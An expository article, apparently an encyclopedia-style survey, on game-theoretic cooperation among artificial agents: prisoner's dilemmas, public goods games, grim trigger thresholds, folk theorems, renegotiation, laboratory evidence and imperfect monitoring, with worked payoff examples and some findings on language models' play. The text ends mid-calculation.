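# Cooperation among artificial agents: repeated games, enforcement, reputation and mutual prediction

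## Why do self-interested agents fail to cooperate when they meet only once?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded it in 1944, and economists, biologists and computer scientists now share its vocabulary. One of its main subjects is cooperation, which here means agents improving their joint welfare when this is difficult. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed making such problems a field of AI research, in part because machines will often act on behalf of particular people. In one of their examples, a self-driving car may be willing to let another cross its lane only if the other commits to not staying there.

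The standard model of the difficulty is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it at the RAND Corporation in early 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added a story to make it accessible to an audience of psychologists. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can get only token sentences on firearms charges. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, and yet both prefer the outcome in which neither confesses. (Cooperation here means cooperation between the robbers. The bank may see it differently, and agents that cooperate well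 with each other can do so at the expense of outsiders, as sellers do when they jointly keep prices up.)

### The running game

The payoffs below come from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which language models play games of this type. In each cell, the first number is agent A's payoff and the second is agent B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
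| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

These numbers, called payoffs, measure how good each outcome is for an agent, counting everything the agent cares about. A strategy is a plan for what to do in every situation that can come up. When two agents meet once and choose at the same time, a strategy is just an action, or a probability for each action.

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns A 1 point more in either case, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. Game theorists say that defecting strictly dominates cooperating. B has the same payoffs and reaches the same conclusion, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each player has to know only its own payoffs. It doesn't need to believe that the other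 is rational or know what the other wants.

Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. An agent that switches to cooperation while the other defects drops from 1 to 0. No other outcome is an equilibrium, because either agent can move from 2 to 3 by abandoning mutual cooperation, and a lone cooperator can move from 0 to 1 by defecting. Yet mutual defection is also the only outcome that both players would agree to leave for another. A move from any of the other three makes at least one player worse off.

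Some natural remedies don't remove the incentive to defect. If B promises beforehand to cooperate and A believes the promise, A still gets 2 points for cooperating and 3 for defecting, so A defects. The same happens if B visibly commits to cooperating before A moves. If a trusted third party recommends that both cooperate, each gains a point by ignoring the advice. Tewolde and colleagues set aside all three devices (cheap talk, commitment by a leader and correlated recommendations) because defection stays dominant under each of them.

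The table also fits in one line. If A cooperates with probability p and B with probability q, A's expected payoff is

1 + 2q − p.

Tewolde and colleagues reproduce reasoning in which Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, derives this formula, identifies p as the only variable it controls, and sets p to zero. Recent models told to maximise their own points generally defect in single encounters. In the formula, A's own cooperation only lowers A's payoff, by 1, and the benefit of 2 comes entirely from B's choice.

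### Donation games and public goods games

Biologists usually write the problem in that form. In the donation game, an agent can incur a cost c to give another agent a larger benefit b. When two agents make this choice at the same time, mutual cooperation gives each b − c, a lone defector gets b, a lone cooperator gets −c, and mutual defection gives each 0. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) notes that these payoffs always form a prisoner's dilemma. With b = 2 and c = 1, the payoffs are 1, 2, −1 and 0. Adding 1 point to each gives 2, 3, 0 and 1, the payoffs in the running game. The two games are strategically the same because adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change how the payoffs compare.

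A prisoner's dilemma splits up this way only when the gain from defecting is the same against a cooperator as against a defector. When it does, the ratio c/b alone describes how hard the dilemma is, and many of the conditions for stable cooperation are thresholds on that ratio. The ratio is 1/2 in the running game, but it varies considerably across experiments. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), an experiment with language model agents, a donor pays 1 to give 5, so the ratio is 1/5. Cooperation is easier to achieve there than in the running game, and comparisons of raw cooperation rates across papers should allow for this difference.

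If two agents met repeatedly, they could take turns exploiting each other, each collecting 3 in one round and 0 in the next. Each would average 1.5 per round, less than the 2 from steady cooperation. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, emphasises that taking turns pays better in some other prisoner's dilemmas, where full cooperation is therefore not the best goal.

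The usual model for more than two agents is the public goods game. Each player has an endowment and can keep it or put it into a shared pot. The pot grows by some multiplier, and all players share it equally, including those who put nothing in. Tewolde and colleagues use three players with one point each and a multiplier of 1.5, so each contribution gives every player half a point.

| Number of the other two who contribute | Payoff if you contribute | Payoff if you keep your point |
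|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

In every row, a player gets 0.5 more by keeping its point than by contributing it, yet three contributors get 1.5 each and three keepers get 1. This conflict exists whenever the multiplier is greater than 1, so that the group gains from each contribution, but less than n, the number of players, so that the contributor gets back less than it put in. If the multiplier stays the same, a contributor gets back even less in a larger group. With 100 players and a multiplier of 1.5, it recovers 0.015 of its point.

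This three-player game is about as severe as the running game. A contributor gives up half a point net and the other two players together gain one point, so the others again gain twice what the contributor gives up. *Coopshift* (2026), which has language models play a three-player donation game, uses the same ratio and varies it from 1.1 to 2.4.

This reasoning is much older than game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry illustrates it with an example drawn from Plato's references to the Battle of Delium, though it acknowledges that this reading is probably anachronistic. A soldier thinks that if the defence will hold, his own presence will hardly matter, and if it will fail, staying is even more dangerous. Either way, he does better to run. If all the soldiers reason like this, the line breaks. This can happen even if every one of them is brave and would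 have preferred that all stand and fight.

All these games are social dilemmas: each player gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do or are expected to do, yet all do better if all cooperate. Expectations matter in games that take more steps of reasoning, such as the traveler's dilemma. In Tewolde and colleagues' version, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise, the lower seller earns its own price plus 2 and the higher seller earns the lower price minus 2. Two sellers at 5 earn 5 each, but a seller who names 4 against 5 earns 6, and naming 4 is never worse than naming 5. Once each seller rules out 5 for both of them, the same argument rules out 4 and then 3, so both name 2. A seller who doubts that the other will reason this way has less reason to name 2, whereas such doubts don't weaken the case for defecting in the running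 example.

Some cooperation problems are milder. In the stag hunt, each player does best by matching the other, so mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium and the difficulty is trusting the other player to cooperate. In the snowdrift game, each does best by doing the opposite of the other. Nowak calls the prisoner's dilemma the most stringent of these two-player games. This makes it a good test, because a mechanism that supports cooperation there must overcome a temptation to defect that exists whatever the partner does.

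### Selection leads to the same place

The argument so far has assumed agents that compare payoffs, but cooperation also fails among agents that do not reason. Replicator dynamics is a model of selection in which strategies that earn more than the average grow as a share of the population. Hauert's *Mathematical Models of Cooperation* derives the equation for the donation game, and the running game gives the same equation with c = 1.

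Let x be the share of cooperators in a large population whose members meet at random. A cooperator earns 2x on average, a defector earns 1 + 2x, and the population as a whole averages 1 + x. The share of cooperators changes at the rate

x × (2x − (1 + x)) = −x(1 − x),

which is negative whenever both types are present. Even a population of 99% cooperators falls to half after about 4.6 units of time in this model and to 1% after about 9.2. The average payoff slides from nearly 2 to nearly 1 along the way. At every moment the defectors are doing better than the cooperators around them, and the whole population is getting poorer.

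An artificial agent's "offspring" can be copies or customers. Tewolde and colleagues use replicator dynamics to model a society whose users keep switching to whichever language model has been scoring better. These users need not intend any harm or know that the agents are playing a game.

### What "self-interested" means for a machine

In this theory, an agent is self-interested if it pursues its own objective and gives no weight to the other agent's, even if its objective is unselfish. An agent that raises money for a hospital can therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma with one that raises money for a school. Artificial agents get their objectives in different ways depending on how people build them, and the evidence on their cooperation comes from three rather different kinds of agent.

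Fixed programs follow a rule that a person wrote in advance, such as "always defect" or "defect if the other defected last time". Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, which began around 1980, matched such programs against each other. A program of this kind has no objective beyond its rule. Any self-interest comes from its author, who chose the rule to earn points for it, or from selection, which kept the rules that earned the most.

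Reinforcement learners try actions, receive a numerical reward after each, and shift towards the actions that earned more. A learner is self-interested when its reward is only its own payoff. In a one-off dilemma, such a learner tends to defect, because defecting earns more whatever its partner does. However, *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that two learners playing the prisoner's dilemma can reach high cooperation, low cooperation or full defection, depending on the settings of the learning algorithm.

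Language model agents read a description of the game, and of any past play, and answer with an action. Their self-interest comes from an instruction. The prompt in *CoopEval* tells the model to maximise its total points, and it labels the actions A0 and A1 so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" do not influence the answer, though Gemini recognised the prisoner's dilemma anyway. The same model can play any game that someone can describe, whereas researchers have to build fixed programs and reinforcement learners for each setting. The drawback is that an instruction controls behaviour less strictly than a coded rule or a reward. A model has habits from its training and may not follow the instruction. Tewolde and colleagues saw cases in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, worked out that an action was dominant and then randomised to "stay unpredictable".

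In the running game, an agent that cooperates gives up 1 point and the other agent gains 2. An agent that values the other's points more than half as much as its own will therefore cooperate even in a single encounter, and given what it values, it is right to. It faces no dilemma, because its payoff includes the other agent's points as well as its own. So when a model in an experiment cooperates once with a stranger, it may have misjudged the game, or it may have been pursuing something besides its own points.

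Cooperation can come from an agent's goals or character, or from circumstances in which cooperating serves its interests. Developers can shape character directly, by prompting a model to take on a prosocial persona or by fine-tuning it (training it further) towards moral choices. This approach can work in a single anonymous meeting, where nothing else does. Tewolde and colleagues object that it relies on users and model providers choosing to deploy such agents, and they cite findings that training models to reason has made them less cooperative. The replicator calculation supports their objection, because the first defector among unconditional cooperators earning 2 each earns 3. The objection seems strongest where many users pick agents by their results, and weaker where a few developers set the dispositions of nearly all the agents in use.

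The rest of the discussion is mainly about cooperation that benefits the cooperator, among agents that give no weight to each other's interests. In the running game, a cooperator gives up 1 point, so something beyond the single round has to return at least that much to it, and the return has to depend on its having cooperated.

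## How can the prospect of future rounds make cooperation stable?

Suppose that after each round of the running game, A and B play another with probability δ. Neither knows which round will be the last, and much of what follows does not hold if they do. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so with δ = 0.8 they play five on average. Because A's choice now can affect what B does later, A can regain the point it gives up by cooperating.

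Economists usually treat δ as patience, the weight an agent gives to the next round's payoff relative to this one's. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013), in *Repeated games for multiagent systems*, find it more natural for artificial agents to treat δ as the probability that another round follows. It is questionable whether a machine should discount the future as people do, but any machine can break down. The formulas are the same under both interpretations, and if both apply, δ is the discount factor multiplied by the continuation probability.

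### The grim trigger strategy

An agent playing grim cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. Whether this threat is enough depends partly on the four payoffs, which are customarily labelled T, the temptation to defect on a cooperator (3 in the running game); R, the reward for mutual cooperation (2); P, the punishment for mutual defection (1); and S, the lone cooperator's payoff (0).

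Suppose B plays grim. If A always cooperates, it expects

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

If A defects now, it gets T once. B then defects for ever, A can do no better than defect too, and A expects

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the running game, the lowest δ that sustains cooperation is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. With δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 2/0.2 = 10 and defecting is worth 3 + 0.8/0.2 = 7, so A cooperates. With δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 3.33 and defecting is worth 3.67, so A defects. Planning to defect later doesn't help, because A will face the same comparison in every later round.

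By defecting, A gains 1 point immediately but loses 1 point in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is 4 when δ is 0.8 and two-thirds when δ is 0.4, so A expects a net loss from defecting in the first case and a net gain in the second. When δ is below 1/2, no other strategy can sustain mutual cooperation either, because permanent defection is the worst B can do to A.

A bigger temptation raises the threshold and a worse punishment lowers it. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* describes two building contractors who each get 3 if both bid high and 1 in a price war, while a contractor who undercuts the other gets 5. The temptation and the loss from a price war are both twice as large as in the running game, so the threshold is again 1/2. Burkov and Chaib-draa use a prisoner's dilemma that matches the running game except that it pays 0 for mutual defection and −1 to a lone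 cooperator, and its threshold is lower, at 1/3.

### Would an agent carry out the threat?

When δ is at least 1/2, two agents playing grim are in a Nash equilibrium. But if the threat works, nobody has to carry it out, so a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that an agent would abandon if the other agent defected. Subgame perfect equilibrium rules this out by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those the strategies would never produce.

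Grim passes this test in the running game. After a defection, each agent expects the other to defect forever, and defecting in return earns 1 per round instead of 0. Grim fails in another example from Burkov and Chaib-draa, a snowdrift game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, where each player loses 2 if both defect but only 1 if it cooperates with a defector. An agent that had threatened permanent defection would do better to cooperate, so a partner that foresaw this would not be deterred.

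When δ is below 1, checking every history only requires showing that no agent can gain, at any point, by departing from its strategy once and then returning to it. Game theorists call this the one-shot deviation principle.

### The folk theorem

Threats can also support outcomes other than steady cooperation. The general results, known as folk theorems, concern average payoffs per round.

A set of payoffs is feasible if the players can reach it by averaging over a mix of outcomes. In the running game, the feasible pairs fill the four-sided figure with corners (2, 2), (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3). A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it plays its best response. Here that is 1 for each player, because either player can hold the other to 1 by defecting and can guarantee itself at least 1 in the same way.

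The basic theorem says that for any feasible payoffs above every player's minmax, the repeated game has a Nash equilibrium that yields them on average, provided the discount factor δ is close enough to 1. The proof uses a general form of grim trigger. The players follow an agreed plan, and if one departs from it, the others hold that player to its minmax for ever. This assumes that everyone sees every action (perfect monitoring). The proof doesn't show that the threat is credible, because punishing a player for ever may hurt the punishers more than it is worth to them.

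James Friedman's version, from the early 1970s, avoids the problem by using a milder threat. After any departure, the players switch to a Nash equilibrium of the single round and play it forever. No player can gain by deviating from it alone, so the threat is credible. However, this method supports only payoffs that are better for everyone than that equilibrium. In the running example, harsher threats would not support any additional payoffs, because mutual defection is both the equilibrium and the minmax outcome.

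Elsewhere the difference can decide whether cooperation is possible. Burkov and Chaib-draa take an example from the economist Dilip Abreu in which two firms choose low, medium or high output. Each earns 10 if both choose low, but a firm that switches to medium gets 15. In the single-round equilibrium both choose medium and earn 7 each, so Friedman's threat works only if δ is at least (15 − 10)/(15 − 7) = 5/8. Abreu's harsher punishment works at a lower value, δ = 4/7. For one round the offender must produce medium output while the other firm produces high, and the offender loses 4. From then on the offender produces low and earns 3 per round, while the other firm produces medium and earns 15. The offender's discounted average over the whole punishment is 0, its minmax. The punisher earns 5 in the first round when it could have earned 7 by producing medium, but it accepts this because it earns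 15 in every later round.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that credible threats can support every outcome in the basic theorem when there are two players. If either player departs from the plan, each holds the other to its minmax for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the plan. If either stops punishing early, the punishment starts again. It must last long enough to wipe out the gain from cheating, but be short enough that enduring it is better than being held to the minmax forever.

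With three or more players this can fail, because there may be no set of actions that holds everyone down at once. Nor is it enough to punish those who fail to punish, then those who fail to punish them, and so on. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which punishing costs the punisher more than it costs the offender. Each threat then needs a longer one behind it, and when δ is below 1 the distant rounds count for too little to make the longer threats any harsher. They therefore reward the punishers. Their strategies have three phases:

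1. Everyone follows the agreed plan.
2. If player j departs from it, the others hold j to its minmax for a set number of rounds.
3. Play then moves permanently to a new plan that gives every player except j a small bonus.

If any player k deviates during phase 2 or 3, phase 2 starts again with k as the target. An offender gains nothing by resisting, because it can't get more than its minmax payoff while the others punish it, and resisting only prolongs the punishment. A punisher that shirks avoids losses over a limited number of rounds but permanently loses its bonus, which is worth more than those losses if δ is close enough to 1.

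The extra condition is that it must be possible to reward the punishers without rewarding the offender. Fudenberg and Maskin express this by requiring the set of feasible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players. In their counterexample, three players each pick one of two options, and all of them get 1 if the three picks match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by picking differently from each other, but they also get 0, and any later reward for them would reward the offender too. No subgame perfect equilibrium of the repeated game gives the players an average payoff below 1/4, however patient they are. Abreu, Dutta and Smith later showed that a weaker condition is enough: no two players may have equivalent payoffs (Manea 2016, *Repeated Games*). Two copies of an agent that serve the same owner would violate even this condition. They could still cooperate,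 but the theorem would no longer guarantee that a group containing them can use its harshest punishments.

### The renegotiation objection

Even when a threat is subgame perfect, so that neither agent wants to abandon it alone, the two may want to abandon it together. After a defection, two agents playing grim get 1 point per round forever when they could get 2, and either could propose forgetting the incident. If they would accept such a proposal, the punishment was never a real threat. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) considered it inconsistent to assume that players can agree to cooperate at the start but not after one of them has cheated.

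An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a situation that is worse for both players than another situation the same strategies could lead to. The grim strategy fails this test, but a different punishment can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The offender must cooperate while the victim defects, and then both go back to cooperating.

In the running game, one round of this penance is enough. Take δ = 0.8 again. An offender that accepts the penance gets 0 now and 2 per round afterwards, for a discounted total of 8. If it defects instead, it gets 1 now and still owes the penance, for a total of 1 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.4, so it does better to accept. Cheating in the first place yields 3 + 0.8 × 8 = 9.4, less than the 10 from cooperating. The victim expects 3 + 8 = 11 from the start of the penance, more than the 10 from forgiving at once, so it has no reason to renegotiate.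 The offender's two conditions, for accepting the penance and for not cheating, both hold exactly when δ ≥ 1/2, the same threshold as for grim.

Joseph Farrell conjectured in 1983 that only permanent defection would survive renegotiation in this game. Van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) refuted the conjecture with punishments that benefit the punisher. Such punishments are more limited in a market where the firm with the lower price takes all the customers. Farrell and Maskin found that two firms in this market can use them to share the full monopoly profit only if each gets at least almost a third of it. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon's *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”* (2019) found an error in the proof of Farrell and Maskin's general theorem and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions. The penance calculation above doesn't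 depend on that theorem.

How much the objection matters depends on the agents. A fixed program playing grim will defect for ever after a defection, whatever its partner proposes. The objection applies much more to language model agents that can exchange messages. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* also raises an unsettled question about the bargaining, since most of this theory doesn't specify what happens when one player rejects the other's proposal.

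### Too many equilibria

The folk theorem shows that cooperation is possible but doesn't guarantee it. Permanent defection remains a subgame perfect equilibrium of the repeated running game at every value of δ. If B will defect whatever A does, A can only lose by cooperating, however many rounds remain.

Many lopsided outcomes are also equilibria. Suppose A and B both cooperate for two rounds, A defects on a cooperating B in the third, and the cycle then repeats, with permanent defection as the penalty for any departure. With δ = 0.9, A expects about 23 points and B about 14, whereas steady cooperation would give them 20 each. B still has no reason to depart from the cycle. It is most tempted to defect in the round just before A exploits it, but even then it expects 13.4 points from continuing and only 12 from defecting.

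Applied work often assumes that players will settle on one of the best equilibria available. That assumption skips the difficulty of choosing without knowing what the other will choose. For the running game with δ = 0.8, suppose that an agent considers only grim and constant defection. Its expected totals are:

| | Partner plays grim | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Play grim** | 10 | 4 |
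| **Always defect** | 7 | 5 |

Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If the partner plays grim with probability p, grim is the better choice when

10p + 4(1 − p) ≥ 7p + 5(1 − p),

which simplifies to p ≥ 1/4. An agent should start with grim only if it gives at least a 1/4 chance that its partner will do the same. Grim risks 1 point, lost in the first round to a constant defector, in order to gain 3.

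For other values of δ above 1/2, the required probability in the running game is (1 − δ)/δ. It is close to 1 just above the threshold, 1/2 at δ = 2/3 and 1/9 at δ = 0.9. When it is 1/2 or less, grim is at least as good a reply to a partner that is equally likely to play either strategy, and game theorists say that cooperation is risk dominant. The condition for this in general is

δ ≥ (T + P − R − S)/(T − S).

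Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived a stricter threshold of this kind from axioms about how players choose among equilibria.

The probability an agent must assign to its partner playing grim, for grim to be worth playing, depends on S, the payoff of a lone cooperator, whereas the grim threshold does not. If S fell from 0 to −3 in the running game, grim would still be an equilibrium for δ ≥ 1/2, but at δ = 0.8 the required probability would rise from 1/4 to 4/7.

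### What people do in the laboratory

Economists have tested these thresholds on people, usually students playing for money. A computer decides at random after each round whether the game continues, and each person plays a series of such games with changing partners. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and about 157,000 choices.

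Their results support the theory, but only once people have had practice. They used a statistical model of the pooled data to estimate the effect of raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 in one particular prisoner's dilemma. First-round cooperation would rise by 13 percentage points in the first game a person plays, 39 points in the seventh and 61 points in the fifteenth. This is probably why early experiments, in which subjects played only one game per condition, found a weak effect of repetition.

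In the seventh game, 14% of people cooperated in the first round where δ was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium, and only 49% did where it was high enough. The risk of cooperating while the other player defects explains much of the remaining variation. Two experiments used a δ of 0.875, well above the grim threshold in both. In one, playing grim was worthwhile if there was at least a 5% chance that the other player did too, and 86% cooperated. In the other, a lone cooperator lost far more, so the chance had to be at least 35%, and 30% cooperated.

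Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, extended the collection to 161 sessions, leaving out one-off games. The averages below cover all rounds. The last column gives the corresponding δ in the running game.

| Status of cooperation | Average cooperation rate | δ in the running game |
|---|---|---|
| Not an equilibrium | 10.5% | below 1/2 |
| An equilibrium, but not risk dominant | 18.6% | 1/2 to 2/3 |
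| Risk dominant | 53.6% | above 2/3 |

Cooperation rises much more at the risk-dominance threshold than at the grim threshold, so for people, passing the grim threshold makes rather little difference by itself. But passing the risk-dominance threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation. The required chance is 1/4 in the running game at δ = 0.8. In two experiments where it was slightly lower, at about 0.22, only 44% and 30% of people cooperated at the start of the seventh game. The figure was 70% with payoffs equivalent to the running game's and δ = 0.9, where the required chance is 1/9.

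Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder also tested how well the distance between δ and the risk-dominance threshold predicts average cooperation in sessions that they had held back. A straight-line fit on that distance alone cut the squared error by 63%, compared with guessing the overall average every time. A simulation of learning cut it by 73%, about as much as the best machine-learning method they tried. In the simulation, players become more likely to repeat an opening move that has paid well and less likely to repeat one that has paid badly. (Researchers have since applied similar risk measures to learning algorithms.)

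Opening moves matter so much because pairs tend to continue as they start. People cooperated 97% of the time after a round of mutual cooperation and 5% of the time after mutual defection. Over a session, first-round cooperation rose when δ was more than 0.15 above the risk-dominance threshold, stayed at around 50% when δ was between 0 and 0.15 above it, and fell when δ was below the threshold. The running game at δ = 0.8 is in the middle range, 0.13 above its threshold. Simulated groups in this range often ended up with very different cooperation rates under identical rules and payoffs, because chance had given them different early partners and opening moves. After 10,000 games, 90% of the simulated cooperation rates still spanned 0% to 79%.

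## What goes wrong when the end is known, actions are misread or computing power is limited?

The thresholds so far apply to agents that never know which round is the last, see every move correctly and can compute an equilibrium, however hard that is. Software agents will often fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Two agents handling a contract for ten deliveries know which delivery is the last, messages get lost, and a game with many players and options may be too large to solve.

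### A known last round

Suppose A and B know that they will play the running game exactly three times. In round 3, neither can influence any later round, so both defect, as they would in a single encounter. In round 2, each knows that the other will defect in round 3 whatever happens now. Cooperating would lose a point and gain nothing later, so both defect again, and the same reasoning then applies to round 1. They finish with 3 points each instead of 6.

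Game theorists call this backward induction. It also works for a thousand rounds, and the agents don't need to know the exact length. If a platform stops every game at round 1,000, both agents will defect in that round if they reach it, so they will also defect in round 999, and so on back to the start. This holds even if nearly all games end by chance long before the cap.

When a single round has only one Nash equilibrium, the only subgame perfect equilibrium of a repeated game with a known length is to play it in every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, even threats that an agent wouldn't carry out can't sustain cooperation. In the last round in which either agent would cooperate, that agent gains 1 point by defecting instead, and it loses nothing later because both were going to defect in the remaining rounds anyway.

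The theorem fails if the single round has a second, worse equilibrium that the agents can use as a threat. Suppose either agent can also walk away from a round, which gives both −1. Both walking away is an equilibrium, since neither can change the result alone. In a two-round game, the agents can then cooperate in round 1, and in round 2 defect if both cooperated or walk away if either didn't. Defecting in round 1 earns 3 − 1 = 2 in total, while cooperating earns 2 + 1 = 3. Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna used this idea to prove a folk theorem for finite games in 1985, although it is open to the renegotiation objection, because after a defection both agents would rather not walk away.

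Backward induction also requires more deeply nested beliefs as the game gets longer. With three rounds, A must be confident in round 1 that B will be confident in round 2 that A will defect in round 3. With a hundred rounds, the beliefs are nested about a hundred deep. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a small doubt can make a large difference. In their model, there is a small chance that one player is committed to tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. The arithmetic is easier if we replace tit for tat with grim.

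Suppose A thinks there is a 1% chance that B is a fixed program playing grim, and that B otherwise maximises its own points. Nobody has defected yet and n rounds remain. If A defects now, it gets at most 3 in this round and 1 in each later one, or n + 2 in total. If A cooperates until B defects, it gets 2n against the program. Against the other kind of B it gets at least n − 1, because being exploited once costs it one point compared with mutual defection. On average, A's cooperation therefore earns at least

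0.01 × 2n + 0.99 × (n − 1) = 1.01n − 0.99,

which is more than n + 2 whenever n is at least 300. So A won't be the first to defect while 300 rounds remain. A payoff-maximising B can foresee this. If it defected early, it would reveal that it wasn't the program and would get mutual defection from then on, so it imitates the program until about 300 rounds remain. In a game of 10,000 rounds, the two cooperate in at least 97% of them.

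This bound is loose, because it assumes that a B without the commitment does whatever is worst for A. Kreps and colleagues proved in general that the number of rounds with a defection has a ceiling that depends on the chance of commitment but not on the length of the game. If that chance is 10%, the calculation above gives about 30 rounds instead of 300. Fudenberg and Maskin proved in their 1986 paper that a small chance that a player is committed can support nearly any outcome in the folk theorem, if the type of commitment is suitably chosen. So cooperation follows only if the partner might be a reciprocator.

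In 1985, Abraham Neyman showed that limiting the agents' memory can make cooperation an equilibrium even when the end is known. He modelled the agents as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes an action, and the partner's move determines the next state. Constant defection needs one state and grim needs two. To cooperate for 99 rounds against grim and defect in the hundredth, an automaton needs 100 states, because it needs a different state for each round to keep count. With 99 states or fewer, its first defection against grim can come no later than round 99. That defection gains 1 point but loses at least 1 in round 100, so the automaton has no reason to defect, and cooperation throughout is an equilibrium.

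This model describes software poorly, because twenty bits of memory make about a million states, enough to count to the end of almost any game. Neyman extended the result to automata with far more states than rounds, using strategies that make the partner follow a complicated sequence of moves and so use up the memory it would need for counting. Even so, an ordinary program seems unlikely to lose count for that reason. The model fits better when a designer has deliberately left out a round counter.

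### When agents misread each other

Suppose two agents play grim with no known end, and each accidentally defects in 1% of rounds. The chance that at least one slips in a given round is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. The first slip comes after about 50 rounds on average, and both then defect for good. Half of such pairs have stopped cooperating by round 35 and 98% by round 200.

How much this matters depends on δ. At δ = 0.8, most games are short and only about 9% include a slip. At δ = 0.99, 67% do. A higher δ strengthens the threat of punishment, but it also makes games longer, so a slip is more likely to trigger that punishment.

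An obvious solution is to make punishments temporary. In a 1984 paper on cartels, Edward Green and Robert Porter worked out how such punishments can form an equilibrium. Their firms agree to keep output low but see only the market price. A low price may mean that a rival has overproduced, or just that demand was weak. The firms restrict output until the price falls below a trigger level, compete for a fixed number of periods, and then restrict output again. No firm overproduces in equilibrium, so every firm knows that weak demand caused each price war. They still have to compete during those periods, because a firm that expected no punishment would overproduce.

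The same scheme works in the running game. Suppose A and B share a record that raises an alarm in 2% of rounds when both cooperate and in 50% when one defects. The payoffs are now averages over some noise, so neither agent can infer the other's move from its own score. After an alarm, both defect for a set number of rounds and then start afresh. At δ = 0.9, two rounds of punishment are too few and three are enough. With three, each agent loses about 2.6 points per alarm. Defecting gains 1 point but raises the chance of an alarm by 48 percentage points, an expected loss of about 1.1 points after discounting. The agents cooperate for about 50 rounds between punishments, or 94% of the time. With grim, they would stop cooperating for good at the first alarm.

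Write q for the chance of an alarm when one agent defects and p for the chance when both cooperate. The harshest punishment of this kind, which lasts for ever, deters cheating only if

δ(1 + q − 2p) ≥ 1.

With a perfect record (q = 1, p = 0), this is the familiar δ ≥ 1/2. With the noisy record above, δ must be at least 0.685. If false alarms are at least half as frequent as true ones, no amount of patience is enough. Part of the problem is that the alarm doesn't show which agent defected, so both are punished. In 1994, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved a folk theorem for public signals that distinguish one agent's deviation from another's. Agents can then punish a suspect by shifting some of its payoff to the others, so the group loses little overall.

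Patience can make up for poor monitoring. If there are no false alarms, the condition becomes q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ, so the record has to show 11% of defections at δ = 0.9 but only 1% at δ = 0.99. In *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) proved a general limit of this type, which bounds the strength of players' incentives by a function of discounting, the precision of monitoring and the variance of payoffs in equilibrium. Variance matters because players have a reason to cooperate only if their payoffs vary with what others observe.

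They also showed that the bound is tight when δ approaches 1 while monitoring gets steadily worse. Fast machines may be in this position. If two agents start trading a hundred times as often, the next round becomes almost certain, which looks like great patience. But if evidence of cheating still arrives at the same hourly rate, each round carries about a hundredth as much evidence as before, and the extra speed does little for cooperation.

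### When nobody knows what the other saw

So far both agents have seen the same record. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) calls this public monitoring, and uses the term private monitoring when agents may see different signals. Cooperation is harder under private monitoring, even when each agent's information is very good.

Suppose A and B keep separate records, and each independently misreads the other's move 1% of the time. Both plan to play grim. After the first round, A's record shows a defection. A knows that B was going to cooperate, so the entry must be an error. B has almost certainly recorded A's cooperation correctly and is about to cooperate again. Punishing B would end their cooperation because of an error, so A does better to ignore the entry. But if A ignores recorded defections, B can defect without being punished, and the equilibrium breaks down. A shared alarm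 avoids this problem because each agent knows that the other has seen it and is about to punish.

One solution makes A's guesses about B's notes irrelevant. Suppose B always cooperates when its notes show that A cooperated last time, and cooperates with probability 0.433 when they show a defection. By cooperating, A raises the chance that B cooperates next round by

(0.99 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.433) = 0.556.

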